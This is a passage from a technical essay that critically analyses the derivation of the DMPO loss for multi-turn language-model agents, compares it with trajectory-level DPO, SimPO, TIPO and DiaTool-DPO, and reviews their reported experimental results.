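A policy needs a separate partition function in each state because its action probabilities must sum to one in each state. An occupancy measure has to sum to one only once, over all pairs together, so Z is the same number wherever the agent is. (Normalising over whole trajectories also gives a single constant. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) takes that route to trajectory-level DPO, and its constant depends only on the task.) Solving for the reward gives

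r(s, a) = β log( d*(s, a) / d_ref(s, a) ) + β log Z

### What unequal lengths leave behind

Shi and colleagues next apply the Bradley-Terry model to whole trajectories and score each trajectory by its discounted return:

P(τ⁺ preferred to τ⁻) = σ( Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ⁺, aₜ⁺) − Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ⁻, aₜ⁻) )

Every reward in these sums contains β log Z, so a trajectory with T turns contributes (1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) β log Z. With γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 3.439 for the four-turn purchase in the shopping example and 2.710 for the three-turn one. Subtracting one score from the other therefore leaves a term of 0.729 β log Z. The β log Z terms would cancel if both purchases had taken the same number of turns.

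To remove the remainder, Shi and colleagues multiply each discounted sum by (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵀ), using that trajectory's own T:

P(τ⁺ preferred to τ⁻) = σ( (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^T⁺) Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ⁺, aₜ⁺) − (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^T⁻) Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ⁻, aₜ⁻) )

Both trajectories now contribute exactly one β log Z, so the two terms cancel. But this line doesn't follow from the one before it, because it changes the model of preferences from a judge who compares discounted totals to one who compares discounted averages per turn.

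### From visits to turn weights

The loss still contains occupancy measures, which nobody can compute for a real shop or a real conversation, because they depend on how likely each reply of the environment is. Fortunately the loss needs only the ratio of two occupancy measures. Since the state is the full history, the pair (sₜ, aₜ) can occur only at turn t, and only after exactly the actions and replies that the history records. Its occupancy is therefore a product:

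d_π(sₜ, aₜ) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵀ) × γᵗ × P(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) ⋯ π(aₜ|sₜ) × P(s₁|s₀, a₀) ⋯ P(sₜ|sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

As in trajectory-level DPO, the environment's probabilities drop out of the ratio. So do γᵗ and the factor in front, and only the agent's own probabilities remain:

log( d_π(sₜ, aₜ) / d_ref(sₜ, aₜ) ) = ρ(s₀, a₀) + ρ(s₁, a₁) + … + ρ(sₜ, aₜ)

(Shi and colleagues print a product that ends with the action at turn t − 1. Taken literally, it would leave out the action whose reward is in question, and the last turn would have no effect on the loss. Their final formula requires the product to include turn t.)

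Each visit thus brings in the log-ratios of all the turns that led to it. The log-ratio of the first turn appears in every one of the T sums, that of the second turn in all but one, and that of the last turn only once. Exchanging the order of summation collects the terms that belong to each turn, and the coefficient of ρ(sₜ, aₜ) is

φ(t, T) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵀ) × (γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = γᵗ(1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ)/(1 − γᵀ)

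The DMPO loss for one pair is then

L = −log σ( β Σₜ φ(t, T⁺) ρ(sₜ⁺, aₜ⁺) − β Σₜ φ(t, T⁻) ρ(sₜ⁻, aₜ⁻) )

A developer who already trains with trajectory-level DPO can switch to DMPO without new data or a new model. The only change is to multiply each turn's log-ratio by a weight that depends on γ, the turn's position and the trajectory's length. The table gives this weight for each turn of a five-turn trajectory.

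| Discount factor | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ → 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| γ → 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

As γ approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary DPO on the first turn. An agent then learns nothing from a pair of trajectories that open with the same search, however different their purchases are. As γ approaches 1, the weight approaches (T − t)/T, which still declines in equal steps. No choice of γ gives equal weights, so trajectory-level DPO is not a special case of DMPO. The weights decline partly because the discount makes later rewards count for less. They fall even without a discount because an early action affects every later visit.

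For the shopping pair, the log-ratios were 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3 for the better purchase and 0.2, −0.1 and −0.6 for the worse one. With γ = 0.9, DMPO weights the first set by 1, 0.71, 0.45 and 0.21 and the second by 1, 0.63 and 0.30. The weighted sums are 0.737 and −0.042, compared with unweighted sums of 1.5 and −0.5. At β = 0.1, the predicted chance of the right preference is 52% and the loss is 0.655, compared with 55% and 0.598 for trajectory-level DPO. Most of the difference between the two purchases lies in their third turns, which DMPO discounts heavily. Values of β are also not directly comparable between the two losses, because the DMPO weights never exceed 1 and are usually much smaller.

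One version of the DMPO paper gives the weight as (1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ)/(1 − γᵀ), without the factor γᵗ, and Ma and colleagues copy this formula. It cannot be the result of the derivation, because as γ approaches 0 it gives every turn a weight of 1, which is trajectory-level DPO, while Shi and colleagues prove in a corollary that their loss becomes single-turn DPO. They also say that a smaller γ reduces the weight of later turns. This is true of the full formula, but in the shortened one a smaller γ increases the weight of later turns. With γ = 0.9 and five turns, the shortened formula gives weights of 1, 0.84, 0.66, 0.46 and 0.24.

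*LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), which describes training agents for command-line tasks, uses the weight with the missing factor restored and numbers the turns from 1. It also repeats the argument that standard DPO is mathematically suboptimal over several turns because it ignores the changing states. The backward recursion showed that this argument fails when replies are deterministic.

### An optimum that no agent can reach

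The step from the objective to d* treats the occupancy measure as if it could be any probability distribution over state-action pairs. But an agent can visit a state only by starting there or by taking actions that lead there. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, write this requirement as the Bellman flow constraints, with one equation for each state. The visits to a state must equal the discounted visits to the pairs that lead into it, plus any visits from episodes that start there. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the occupancy measures that satisfy these constraints as a convex polytope, a many-sided body inside the space of all distributions. The formula for d* gives the best point in the whole space, which need not lie in the polytope.

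Shi and colleagues concede part of this. They write that the optimum may not always be feasible for an arbitrary reward function, because each new state combines the old state, the action and the reply. What makes histories so restrictive is that each one has a single way in. An agent could reach the same web page from the search results, from a related product or with the back button, so more visits through one route could make up for fewer through another. A history that ends on that page has exactly one predecessor. Its visits are therefore fixed by those of the pair before it:

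Σₐ d_π(sₜ₊₁, a) = γ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) d_π(sₜ, aₜ)

The go-or-stop example violates this equation. The table compares the occupancies that the formula for d* prescribes at β = 1 and γ = 0.9 with those of the policy that actually maximises the objective.

| State-action pair | Reward | Reference | Formula for d* | Best actual policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0 | 0.263 | 0.219 | 0.302 |
| Stop | 0 | 0.263 | 0.219 | 0.225 |
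| Option worth 1 | 1 | 0.118 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Option worth 0 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.098 | 0.073 |
| Wait after stopping | 0 | 0.237 | 0.197 | 0.202 |

The formula gives the second choice a total occupancy of 0.267 + 0.098 = 0.366. But it gives "go" an occupancy of only 0.219, so the total at the next turn can be at most 0.9 × 0.219 = 0.197. The agent would have to make the second choice almost twice as often as it reaches it. The formula also lowers "go" below its reference level because "go" earns nothing immediately, even though it is the only way to reach the reward.

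Substituting d* into the flow equation shows when the formula is attainable. For every action and every state that can follow it, the rewards must satisfy

exp( r(sₜ, aₜ)/β ) = Σₐ π_ref(a|sₜ₊₁) exp( r(sₜ₊₁, a)/β )

Each reward would have to equal a kind of soft average of the rewards available one turn later. Suppose instead that a task gives a reward only at the end, and never a negative one. Before the last turn, the left side is 1, but the right side is greater than 1 whenever the reference policy has any chance of earning a reward with its last action. The formula is therefore infeasible in such tasks whenever the reference policy ever succeeds. The shop and household tasks are of this type, so the concession that the optimum "may not always" be feasible is too weak for the environments in which Shi and colleagues tested DMPO.

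Other researchers who optimise over occupancy measures include the flow constraints from the start. *COptiDICE* (2022) presents such a method for learning from a fixed dataset while keeping costs below a limit. Its closed-form solution doesn't contain the bare reward. It contains an advantage, which is the reward, less a charge for the costs, plus the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one. Brekelmans and colleagues obtain the same value terms by attaching a Lagrange multiplier V(s), a price for violating the constraint, to the flow equation of each state. For the objective of Shi and colleagues, the corrected solution is

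β log( d*(s, a) / d_ref(s, a) ) = r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) − V(s)

where V also absorbs the normalising constant. A term that depends on the state has returned, after DMPO replaced the penalty precisely to get rid of such terms.

### Why the loss can still be right

The state-dependent terms telescope in the discounted sum, as they do in M-DPO. With deterministic replies, multiplying the corrected solution by γᵗ and summing over the turns leaves only the trajectory's discounted return minus V(s₀), and V(s₀) is the same for both trajectories.

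If all trajectories have the same number of turns, the factor (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵀ) is the same for each. The DMPO loss then fits the Bradley-Terry model for discounted returns exactly, even though Shi and colleagues derived it from an infeasible formula. The example confirms this. At the best actual policy, the weighted sums of log-ratios are 0.316 for "go, then the option worth 1" and −0.158 for each of the other two trajectories. The difference, 0.474, is the discounted reward of 0.9 divided by 1.9.

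When the state is the full history, the new penalty is also less new than it looks. Inserting the log-ratios into the KL divergence between occupancy measures gives

KL( d_π ‖ d_ref ) = E Σₜ φ(t, T) KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|sₜ) )

with the expectation taken over the agent's own trajectories. This is the familiar penalty on the policy at every turn, except that its strength falls from β at the first turn to βφ(t, T) later on. In a five-turn episode with γ = 0.9, the agent pays the full price for departing from the reference policy in its first action and 16% of that price in its last. M-DPO charges the same price at each turn. DMPO and M-DPO therefore solve closely related problems, and neither has a theoretical advantage merely because its partition function cancels.

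The DMPO loss also shares a weakness with the M-DPO loss, since a version of M-DPO's luck term remains in it if replies are random. Shi and colleagues argue that, in general, no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in multi-turn dynamic environments. They call DMPO a good approximation that is exact in many cases, but they don't say which. Deterministic replies with a common number of turns are one such case.

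### The objections of the SDPO authors

In an appendix to their paper on SDPO, a loss for segments of dialogues, Ma and colleagues make two objections to the derivation. The first is that DMPO counts the discount twice. They argue that the occupancy measure already contains γᵗ, so the Bradley-Terry model should add up the undiscounted rewards of all state-action pairs. Each pair occurs only once in a dialogue, and they see no reason to weight pairs by when they occur.

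Scoring a trajectory by its discounted return is a defensible modelling choice, because Shi and colleagues define the agent's goal as maximizing the expected discounted return. It also matches the first term of the objective. The loss doesn't count the discount twice, since the factor γᵗ in the occupancy measure cancels between the numerator and denominator of the ratio. The only discount left in the loss is the one in the Bradley-Terry model.

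The corrected solution gives another reason to keep that discount. Without it, the value of each intermediate state would appear with coefficient γ at one turn and −1 at the next, leaving −(1 − γ)V(sₜ) in the sum for every state after the first. These leftover terms would differ between the two trajectories even if the trajectories had the same length.

Removing the discount doesn't lead to the SDPO loss either. Ma and colleagues use the same occupancy measure, sum undiscounted rewards over two segments of equal length, and arrive at a loss that weights every turn equally. But the log-ratio of an early turn still enters the occupancy ratio of each later turn, so their derivation should give the turns of a three-turn segment weights of 3, 2 and 1 once the product includes the current action. Equal weights follow from M-DPO's constant per-turn penalty, which can justify the SDPO loss for deterministic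 replies.

DMPO is less convincing on the empirical question of whether discounted returns describe the preferences in the data. Shi and colleagues treat the expert's trajectory as preferred and a trajectory from the fine-tuned model as rejected, without having a judge compare their discounted returns. The environments score the outcome, so a correct purchase earns the same score after ten turns as after three.

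The second objection, from Ma and colleagues, is that Shi and colleagues introduced the normalisation heuristically, without explaining why it is allowed or what effects it has. This objection is correct. Shi and colleagues explain that the normalisation removes the partition function, which is a reason to want it but not evidence that preferences depend on the average reward per turn.

The assumption can even reverse a preference. Suppose one agent earns 0.7 on its third turn and another earns 1.0 on its fifth. The longer trajectory is better by the environment's own score, and also by discounted return with γ = 0.9 (0.656 against 0.567). After normalisation, the shorter trajectory scores higher (0.209 against 0.160).

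A second side effect of using each trajectory's own length is that shared turns don't cancel, whereas they do in trajectory-level DPO. A shared second turn has a weight of 0.71 in a four-turn trajectory and 0.63 in a three-turn one. If the longer trajectory is preferred, training raises the probability of the shared action only because that trajectory is longer.

Ma and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing segments of equal length. Another solution would be to treat an agent that finishes early as waiting until the step limit N, as Xiong and colleagues do for M-DPO. Both trajectories would then have N turns, the constants would cancel without normalising each trajectory by its own length, and the weight of turn t would be φ(t, N) in both. With a limit of four turns, the weights for the worse purchase in the shopping pair would change from 1, 0.63 and 0.30 to 1, 0.71 and 0.45, the same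 as for the first three turns of the better one. As the limit grows, φ(t, N) approaches the discount γᵗ.

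## What does normalising by length do?

The effect depends on what the developer normalises. Averaging the log-ratios over a trajectory's tokens gives every trajectory the same total weight, however long it is. DMPO normalises rewards instead, and long trajectories still weigh more than short ones. Some researchers pad the shorter trajectory in a pair with empty turns so that both have the same number of turns. Padding can preserve the derivation of M-DPO, but averaging invalidates it even in a deterministic environment. Developers often average anyway, because models trained with the summed loss tend to treat length as a sign of quality. This tendency is well documented in chat models, but only a few small experiments have tested it in agents.

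### Averaging over tokens

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score a response by the average log-probability of its tokens. They also require the preferred response to win by a margin m. For responses y⁺ and y⁻ to a prompt x, with n⁺ and n⁻ tokens, the loss is

L = −log σ( (β/n⁺) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/n⁻) log π(y⁻|x) − m )

SimPO has no reference policy, so training needs less memory and computation. Its loss is also not derived from an objective with a KL penalty, so β only scales the scores.

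Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference policy and averages the log-ratios:

L = −log σ( (β/n⁺) Σₜ ρ(sₜ⁺, aₜ⁺) − (β/n⁻) Σₜ ρ(sₜ⁻, aₜ⁻) )

For an agent, n would count only the tokens of its own actions. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits this loss to Ahrabian and colleagues and says it makes answers more concise and training more stable.

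Values of β aren't interchangeable between the summed and averaged losses. In the averaged loss, with β = 5 and a response of 500 tokens, each token's log-ratio has a coefficient of 0.01, a tenth of its coefficient in a summed loss with β = 0.1. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore distinguishes the coefficient per token from the coefficient per response. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), which compares preference datasets, uses the averaged loss for eight models, with β = 5 for seven of them and 0.5 for the other. It also calls DPO inherently length-normalised, which is true of the version it uses, but the original DPO loss sums the log-ratios without dividing by length.

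### How much weight does a long trajectory get?

We can compare the losses by adding up the coefficients they put on a trajectory's log-ratios, leaving β aside. If all turns have the same number of tokens, averaging gives each of T turns a weight of 1/T, and the total is 1. The plain sum gives a total of T. For DMPO, the weight of turn t is φ(t, T), which we can write as

φ(t, T) = (γᵗ − γᵀ)/(1 − γᵀ)

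Over T turns, the terms γᵗ add up to (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), and the constant γᵀ is subtracted T times. Dividing by 1 − γᵀ gives

Σₜ φ(t, T) = 1/(1 − γ) − Tγᵀ/(1 − γᵀ)

| Weighting of the log-ratios | Total, 5 turns | Total, 20 turns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| DMPO, γ = 0.5 | 1.84 | 2.00 | 1.1 |
| DMPO, γ = 0.9 | 2.79 | 7.23 | 2.6 |
| DMPO, γ → 1 | 3 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
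| Discount γᵗ only, γ = 0.9 | 4.10 | 8.78 | 2.1 |

Under DMPO with γ = 0.9, a 20-turn trajectory has 2.6 times the total weight of a five-turn one. This is less unequal than the plain sum, but the reduction comes from the discount. Weighting each turn by γᵗ alone would be less unequal still, as the last row shows, so DMPO's normalising factor increases the relative weight of long trajectories.

The factor makes the weights on the rewards add up to one. But DMPO replaces the reward at each turn with the sum of the log-ratios up to that turn, so the total weight on the log-ratios still depends on the trajectory's length. This total equals the average position of a turn drawn from the trajectory, with the reward weights as probabilities. As γ approaches 1, every turn becomes equally likely to be drawn, and the total weight for a 20-turn trajectory approaches 10.5.

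Shi and colleagues' derivation doesn't explain why length normalisation works in SimPO, although they say it does. They argue that normalisation helps to eliminate the partition function, but SimPO has no reference policy and therefore no such partition function. SimPO's experiments also concern single responses, for which T = 1 and DMPO's normalising factor equals 1, regardless of how many tokens the response has. Treating each token as a turn doesn't make the explanation fit either, since no choice of γ turns DMPO's declining weights into SimPO's equal ones.

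### What averaging costs

In the stop-or-go example, the optimal policy's log-ratios add up to 0.643 for "go, then the option worth 1" and −0.357 for "stop". If we treat each turn as one token, averaging halves the first sum, because it covers two turns, and leaves the second unchanged. The difference between them becomes 0.322 + 0.357 = 0.68, but the true difference is 1.

The error also affects failures. The averages for "go, then the option worth 0" and "stop" are −0.18 and −0.36, so the longer failure looks better than the shorter, although both earn nothing. The averaged loss would therefore push the policy away from the optimum even with unlimited data.

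How much this matters depends partly on β. Fitting the averaged loss to the true preferences with β = 1 yields a policy that chooses "go" 71% of the time and then takes the better option 88% of the time, compared with 65% and 73% for the optimal policy. It earns more reward but moves too far from the reference, so it scores 0.302 on the penalised objective, where the optimum is 0.357. Doubling β makes the second choice optimal and raises the score to 0.352, but the policy then chooses "go" only 60% of the time, because no single β suits trajectories of both lengths. In this small example, a better β therefore removes most of the shortfall but leaves a small bias.

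### How a model learns length instead of quality

The derivation of the summed loss describes the policy that fits the preferences perfectly, but a model trained on a limited number of pairs may find an easier way to lower the loss. Suppose the preferred answers in a dataset average 400 tokens and the rejected ones 300. The model could become slightly less likely to stop at each point, which makes each token that continues an answer slightly more probable. If this raises every token's log-ratio by 0.01, the summed margin grows by 1, although the content is no better. In the averaged loss, the margin stays the same because the averages for both answers rise by 0.01. *SteadyThought* (2026), which trains reasoning models on preferences between thoughts, similarly uses SimPO rather than DPO because sums of log-ratios make the preference signal depend on length.

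Agents face a related problem because the summed loss gives every turn in a pair the same weight. If a developer pairs a five-turn success with a failure in which the agent wandered until the 20-step limit, four fifths of the terms in the gradient push down the failure's actions, many of which may have been reasonable. Averaging over the turns on each side gives the success and the failure equal weight, but a single decisive mistake in the failure then gets only a twentieth of that side's weight.

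For chat models, Park and Ermon (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO exploits length significantly. They added a length regularisation term to the loss, which improved length-controlled win rates by up to 20% on summarisation and dialogue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites their finding that the scores a DPO-trained model implicitly assigns correlate only weakly with length on preference data like its training data, but substantially on answers sampled from the trained model itself. A developer who checks for length bias only on held-out pairs could therefore miss it.

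Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) came close to isolating the effect in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, although their aim was to make reasoning models answer more briefly. They took mathematics problems that a model with 7 billion parameters had solved in all 16 attempts, and labelled the shortest solution as preferred and the longest as rejected. Since every solution was correct, length was practically the only thing to learn. DPO reduced the average answer on the MATH-500 test from 4,223 to 2,823 tokens, while SimPO reduced it only to 3,750. On the easier GSM8K problems, DPO cut the average from 1,677 to 1,059 tokens, while SimPO left it almost unchanged at 1,687. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

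This result fits the claim that summing makes length easy to learn. It isn't a clean test of averaging, because SimPO also drops the reference policy and adds a margin. Hong and colleagues also warn that both losses depend heavily on their hyperparameters. The result also shows that removing the length signal isn't always good, since a developer may want an agent to finish in fewer turns.

### Does averaging improve the models?

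Meng and colleagues report that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, two automatically judged tests of chat quality, without making answers much longer. These gains again come from three changes to the loss combined. When *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) added length normalisation to its own variant of DPO, scores fell significantly on Arena-Hard and a third chat test, MT-Bench. The paper notes that normalising effectively reduces β, so the drop may come from the same problem of scale as in the stop-or-go example.

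Other corrections for length can also shorten answers too much or fail to shorten them. *BA-DPO* (2026) tests several on MultiPref, a set of comparisons by human annotators, using models with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO, removed 77 to 89% of the extra tokens that DPO had added, but it overcorrected, and the models came to prefer the shorter answer. SamPO, which compares equal numbers of sampled tokens from both answers, left the models' answers longer than DPO's. The automatic judge also gave higher scores to the methods with longer answers, so its scores couldn't be used to decide which correction was best. *BA-DPO* points out that a longer answer is sometimes better, so there is no correct length to aim for.

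Developers have nevertheless adopted the averaged loss in recent models. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, used it for a short stage in training a mathematics model with one billion parameters. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred solutions, and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. Prignano and colleagues averaged the log-ratios so that the difference in reward would not partly reflect the difference in length. After this stage, the model's scores at a context length of 64,000 tokens rose on three of seven benchmarks and fell on four, with changes ranging from +5.7 to −4.9 points. They don't report a run with the summed loss, so we can't tell whether averaging helped.

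### Padding trajectories to a common length

Researchers who add empty turns, like the waiting turns in the derivation of M-DPO, can avoid dividing by length, because dividing both sums by the same padded length would only rescale β.

In *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) pad trajectories in a different way. They train a phone-operating agent for two kinds of user. A privacy-first user wants it to refuse permissions or log out afterwards, while a utility-first user prefers the quickest route. Annotators carried out 151 tasks in both styles. For each kind of user, training treats the trajectory in that user's style as preferred and the other as rejected, although both complete the task.

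The privacy-first trajectory often has additional steps. A language model helped to find where the two diverge, people checked the result, and Lin and colleagues then filled the gaps in the shorter trajectory with an action called "no_action". Their loss, TIPO (Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization), compares the trajectories turn by turn. For turn t, it computes

zₜ = β ρₜ⁺ − β ρₜ⁻

Lₜ = −log σ( mₜ αₜ zₜ )

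and averages Lₜ over the turns. The gate mₜ is 0 if the preferred action is a placeholder and 1 otherwise. The weight αₜ depends on how much better the preferred action suits the user, according to a set of scoring rules. It is the difference between the two actions' scores, divided by the largest possible difference, restricted to the range from 0 to 1 and raised to a chosen power. If that power is positive, a turn on which both actions suit the user equally well has a weight of zero and therefore doesn't affect training. The length of a trajectory then matters only through the number of turns on which the two users' preferences differ.

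Trajectory-level DPO can compare two sums with different numbers of terms. Lin and colleagues' reason for the gate, that DPO has to align trajectories to a common length and then learns from meaningless placeholders, therefore applies only to the turn-by-turn comparison. The placeholders cause trouble because the model has to write "no_action" as an output, and training can change that output's probability and log-ratio, whereas M-DPO's waiting turns involve no output. TIPO also differs from trajectory-level DPO because it adds up separate log-sigmoids instead of taking the log-sigmoid of a sum. It treats the two actions at each position as answers to the same context, although the trajectories may have led to different screens.

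All trained methods in the experiment used the same 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. Step success in the table is the percentage of steps that match the reference trajectory. Compliance measures how closely the agent reproduces the actions each kind of user wants, which are protective for the first and convenient but riskier for the second. Distinction is the percentage of tasks on which the agent behaves clearly differently for the two kinds of user.

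| Method | Step success | Compliance | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 65.2 | 36.9 | 59.3 |
| DPO | 65.3 | 31.9 | 59.3 |
| SimPO | 64.1 | 35.9 | 63.0 |
| TIPO with gate only | 65.3 | 35.5 | 59.3 |
| TIPO with weights only | 65.6 | 38.9 | 63.0 |
| TIPO | 65.6 | 46.2 | 66.7 |

TIPO is clearly ahead on compliance, and the weights contribute more than the gate when each is used alone. But TIPO gets information from the scoring rules about which steps matter for privacy, and the other losses don't have this information. All the methods apparently trained on pairs with placeholders, so the table doesn't show how DPO would have done without placeholders. The distinction scores are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests a test set of 27 tasks. TIPO's lead over SimPO on this measure would then be a single task.

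### Dialogues in which one side is always longer

A model is especially likely to learn length as a shortcut if the preferred trajectory is always the longer one. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *DiaTool-DPO* with an assistant that calls tools in Korean dialogues. If a user asks to convert dollars to euros without naming an amount, the assistant should ask for it instead of inventing one. The preferred dialogues of this kind include additional questions and average 4.1 turns, compared with 2.8 for the rejected ones. When no suitable tool exists, the assistant should decline at once, so the preferred dialogues for these requests have one turn, while the rejected ones average 2.3.

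Jung and colleagues argue that the additional turns inflate the margin in the first group. The loss then treats these pairs as already learned and hardly updates the model. They start from DMPO's weights, divide each by the total for its dialogue and subtract a margin m:

L = −log σ( β Σₜ [φ′(t, T⁺)/ψ(T⁺)] ρ(sₜ⁺, aₜ⁺) − β Σₜ [φ′(t, T⁻)/ψ(T⁻)] ρ(sₜ⁻, aₜ⁻) − m )

φ′(t, T) = (1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ)/(1 − γᵀ),  ψ(T) = Σₜ φ′(t, T)

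Every dialogue now has a total weight of 1, as it would with averaging, but early turns still count for more. With γ = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the weights in a four-turn dialogue are 0.31, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.16.

The formula for φ′ is the shortened version of DMPO's weight, which omits the factor γᵗ. This omission creates much of the imbalance that ψ removes. Before dividing by ψ, a four-turn dialogue has a total weight of 3.27 and a three-turn one 2.43. The full DMPO formula would give 1.73 and 1.57. Shi and colleagues introduced their normalisation to make the constant β log Z cancel. Dividing by ψ undoes this cancellation, because it multiplies the constant by a different number on each side.

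The training data contained 16,794 pairs. The table gives the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on questions that test whether it asks for missing information and whether it declines requests it has no tool for.

| Training | Asks for missing information | Declines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 0.639 | 0.826 |
| Plain summed loss | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| Weights φ′ | 0.778 | 0.870 |
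| Weights φ′/ψ | 0.833 | 0.870 |
| Weights φ′ and margin | 0.778 | 0.913 |
| Weights φ′/ψ and margin | 0.917 | 0.913 |

Most of the improvement over fine-tuning comes from the preference pairs themselves. Imitating only the preferred dialogues also raised the first score to 0.806, but the model's score for calling tools correctly fell from 0.843 to 0.457. The plain summed loss avoided this decline and scored 0.857.

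The effect of normalisation is harder to judge. The scores are consistent with tests of 36 questions in the first column and 23 in the second. Without the margin, dividing by ψ gains two questions over the weights φ′ and one over the plain sum. With the margin, it gains five. Jung and colleagues ran each experiment once, and they didn't combine the plain sum with a margin, which would have shown whether the weights were needed. The gain in declining requests also didn't carry over to two of their own models. The score stayed the same in a model with 3.1 billion parameters and fell from 0.913 to 0.826 in one with 8 billion.

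The weights φ′ alone gave no benefit, and varying γ made no clear difference. Jung and colleagues suspect that the benefit of emphasising early turns doesn't show up on their benchmark because it supplies the correct history before each turn, so early errors can't affect later turns.

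## Does DMPO beat plain trajectory-level DPO in experiments?

DMPO usually scores slightly higher than trajectory-level DPO in the DMPO paper's tests, but those tests don't show that its derivation is the reason. The broadest of them used data in which the rejected trajectories are full of repetition and nonsense, and removing such trajectories seems to have helped more than changing the loss. When Ma and colleagues trained agents with each loss on the same social dialogues, the results were practically equal.

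### ETO as the baseline

The DMPO experiments reuse the tasks and much of the set-up of ETO. In ETO, Song and colleagues paired an agent's failures with the expert's successes and trained the agent on those pairs with the summed loss. They ran two rounds of training in WebShop and ScienceWorld and one in ALFWorld, with three epochs in each round.

The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B as average rewards from 0 to 1. The "unseen" tests contain variations absent from training. For example, an agent that learned to boil water may have to boil lead. RFT trains the agent to imitate both the expert trajectories and its own successful ones. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

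| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.530 | 0.600 | 0.672 |
| RFT | 0.636 | 0.716 | 0.543 | 0.629 | 0.664 |
| PPO | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.517 | 0.221 | 0.291 |
| ETO | 0.674 | 0.738 | 0.650 | 0.686 | 0.724 |

ETO scored highest on all five tests, with its largest gain on the unseen ScienceWorld tasks. RFT learns only from successes and gained much less, which suggests that failures contain useful information. Song and colleagues attribute PPO's collapse in ALFWorld to reinforcement learning's instability and to a reward that records only success or failure.

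Scores in WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for two rounds and later declined. In ALFWorld, the agent scored lower after the second and third rounds than after fine-tuning alone. Song and colleagues suspect overfitting, because every round uses the same tasks and expert trajectories.

ETO also depends on starting from a competent model. Without any expert data, it lowered the WebShop score of the untuned Llama-2 from 0.179 to 0.125. Training the model to imitate its own successes raised the score to 0.484, and adding ETO after that raised it to 0.512.

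### Results with degenerate losers

Shi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the same three environments, using expert trajectories as the preferred ones and trajectories from the fine-tuned models as the rejected ones. The fine-tuned models tended to repeat actions or write meaningless words. In what they call the noisy setting, Shi and colleagues used these degenerate trajectories as the rejected ones. In the clean setting, they removed the degenerate trajectories and used the rest.

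The next table shows the noisy results, averaged over three random seeds, with the spread that Shi and colleagues report.

| Model and test | Trajectory-level DPO | DMPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, WebShop | 0.641 ± 0.002 | 0.666 ± 0.007 | +0.025 |
| Llama-2, ScienceWorld seen | 0.601 ± 0.004 | 0.619 ± 0.003 | +0.018 |
| Llama-2, ScienceWorld unseen | 0.576 ± 0.001 | 0.584 ± 0.005 | +0.008 |
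| Llama-2, ALFWorld seen | 0.474 ± 0.004 | 0.433 ± 0.004 | −0.041 |
| Llama-2, ALFWorld unseen | 0.540 ± 0.005 | 0.550 ± 0.004 | +0.010 |
| Mistral, WebShop | 0.637 ± 0.007 | 0.643 ± 0.008 | +0.006 |
| Mistral, ScienceWorld seen | 0.700 ± 0.003 | 0.708 ± 0.015 | +0.008 |
| Mistral, ScienceWorld unseen | 0.629 ± 0.008 | 0.651 ± 0.004 | +0.022 |
| Mistral, ALFWorld seen | 0.745 ± 0.004 | 0.742 ± 0.012 | −0.003 |
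| Mistral, ALFWorld unseen | 0.883 ± 0.004 | 0.888 ± 0.000 | +0.005 |

DMPO scores higher than DPO in eight of the ten comparisons, but the largest difference in the table favors DPO, on the seen ALFWorld tasks with Llama-2. DMPO's average advantage across all ten is about 0.006. If the two losses were equally good and the comparisons were independent, DMPO would lead in at least eight of them about 5% of the time. The comparisons are not fully independent, because both models are tested on the same tasks.

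The spread over seeds makes the results look more precise than they are, because it measures how much the score changes when the same experiment is rerun on the same tasks, not how much it would change with different tasks. The unseen ALFWorld test has 134 tasks, so a success rate of 55% has a sampling error of about four percentage points. The error of the difference between the two losses is smaller because both were tested on the same tasks, but we can't calculate how much smaller from the published averages. With Mistral, DMPO's lead on this test is less than one task.

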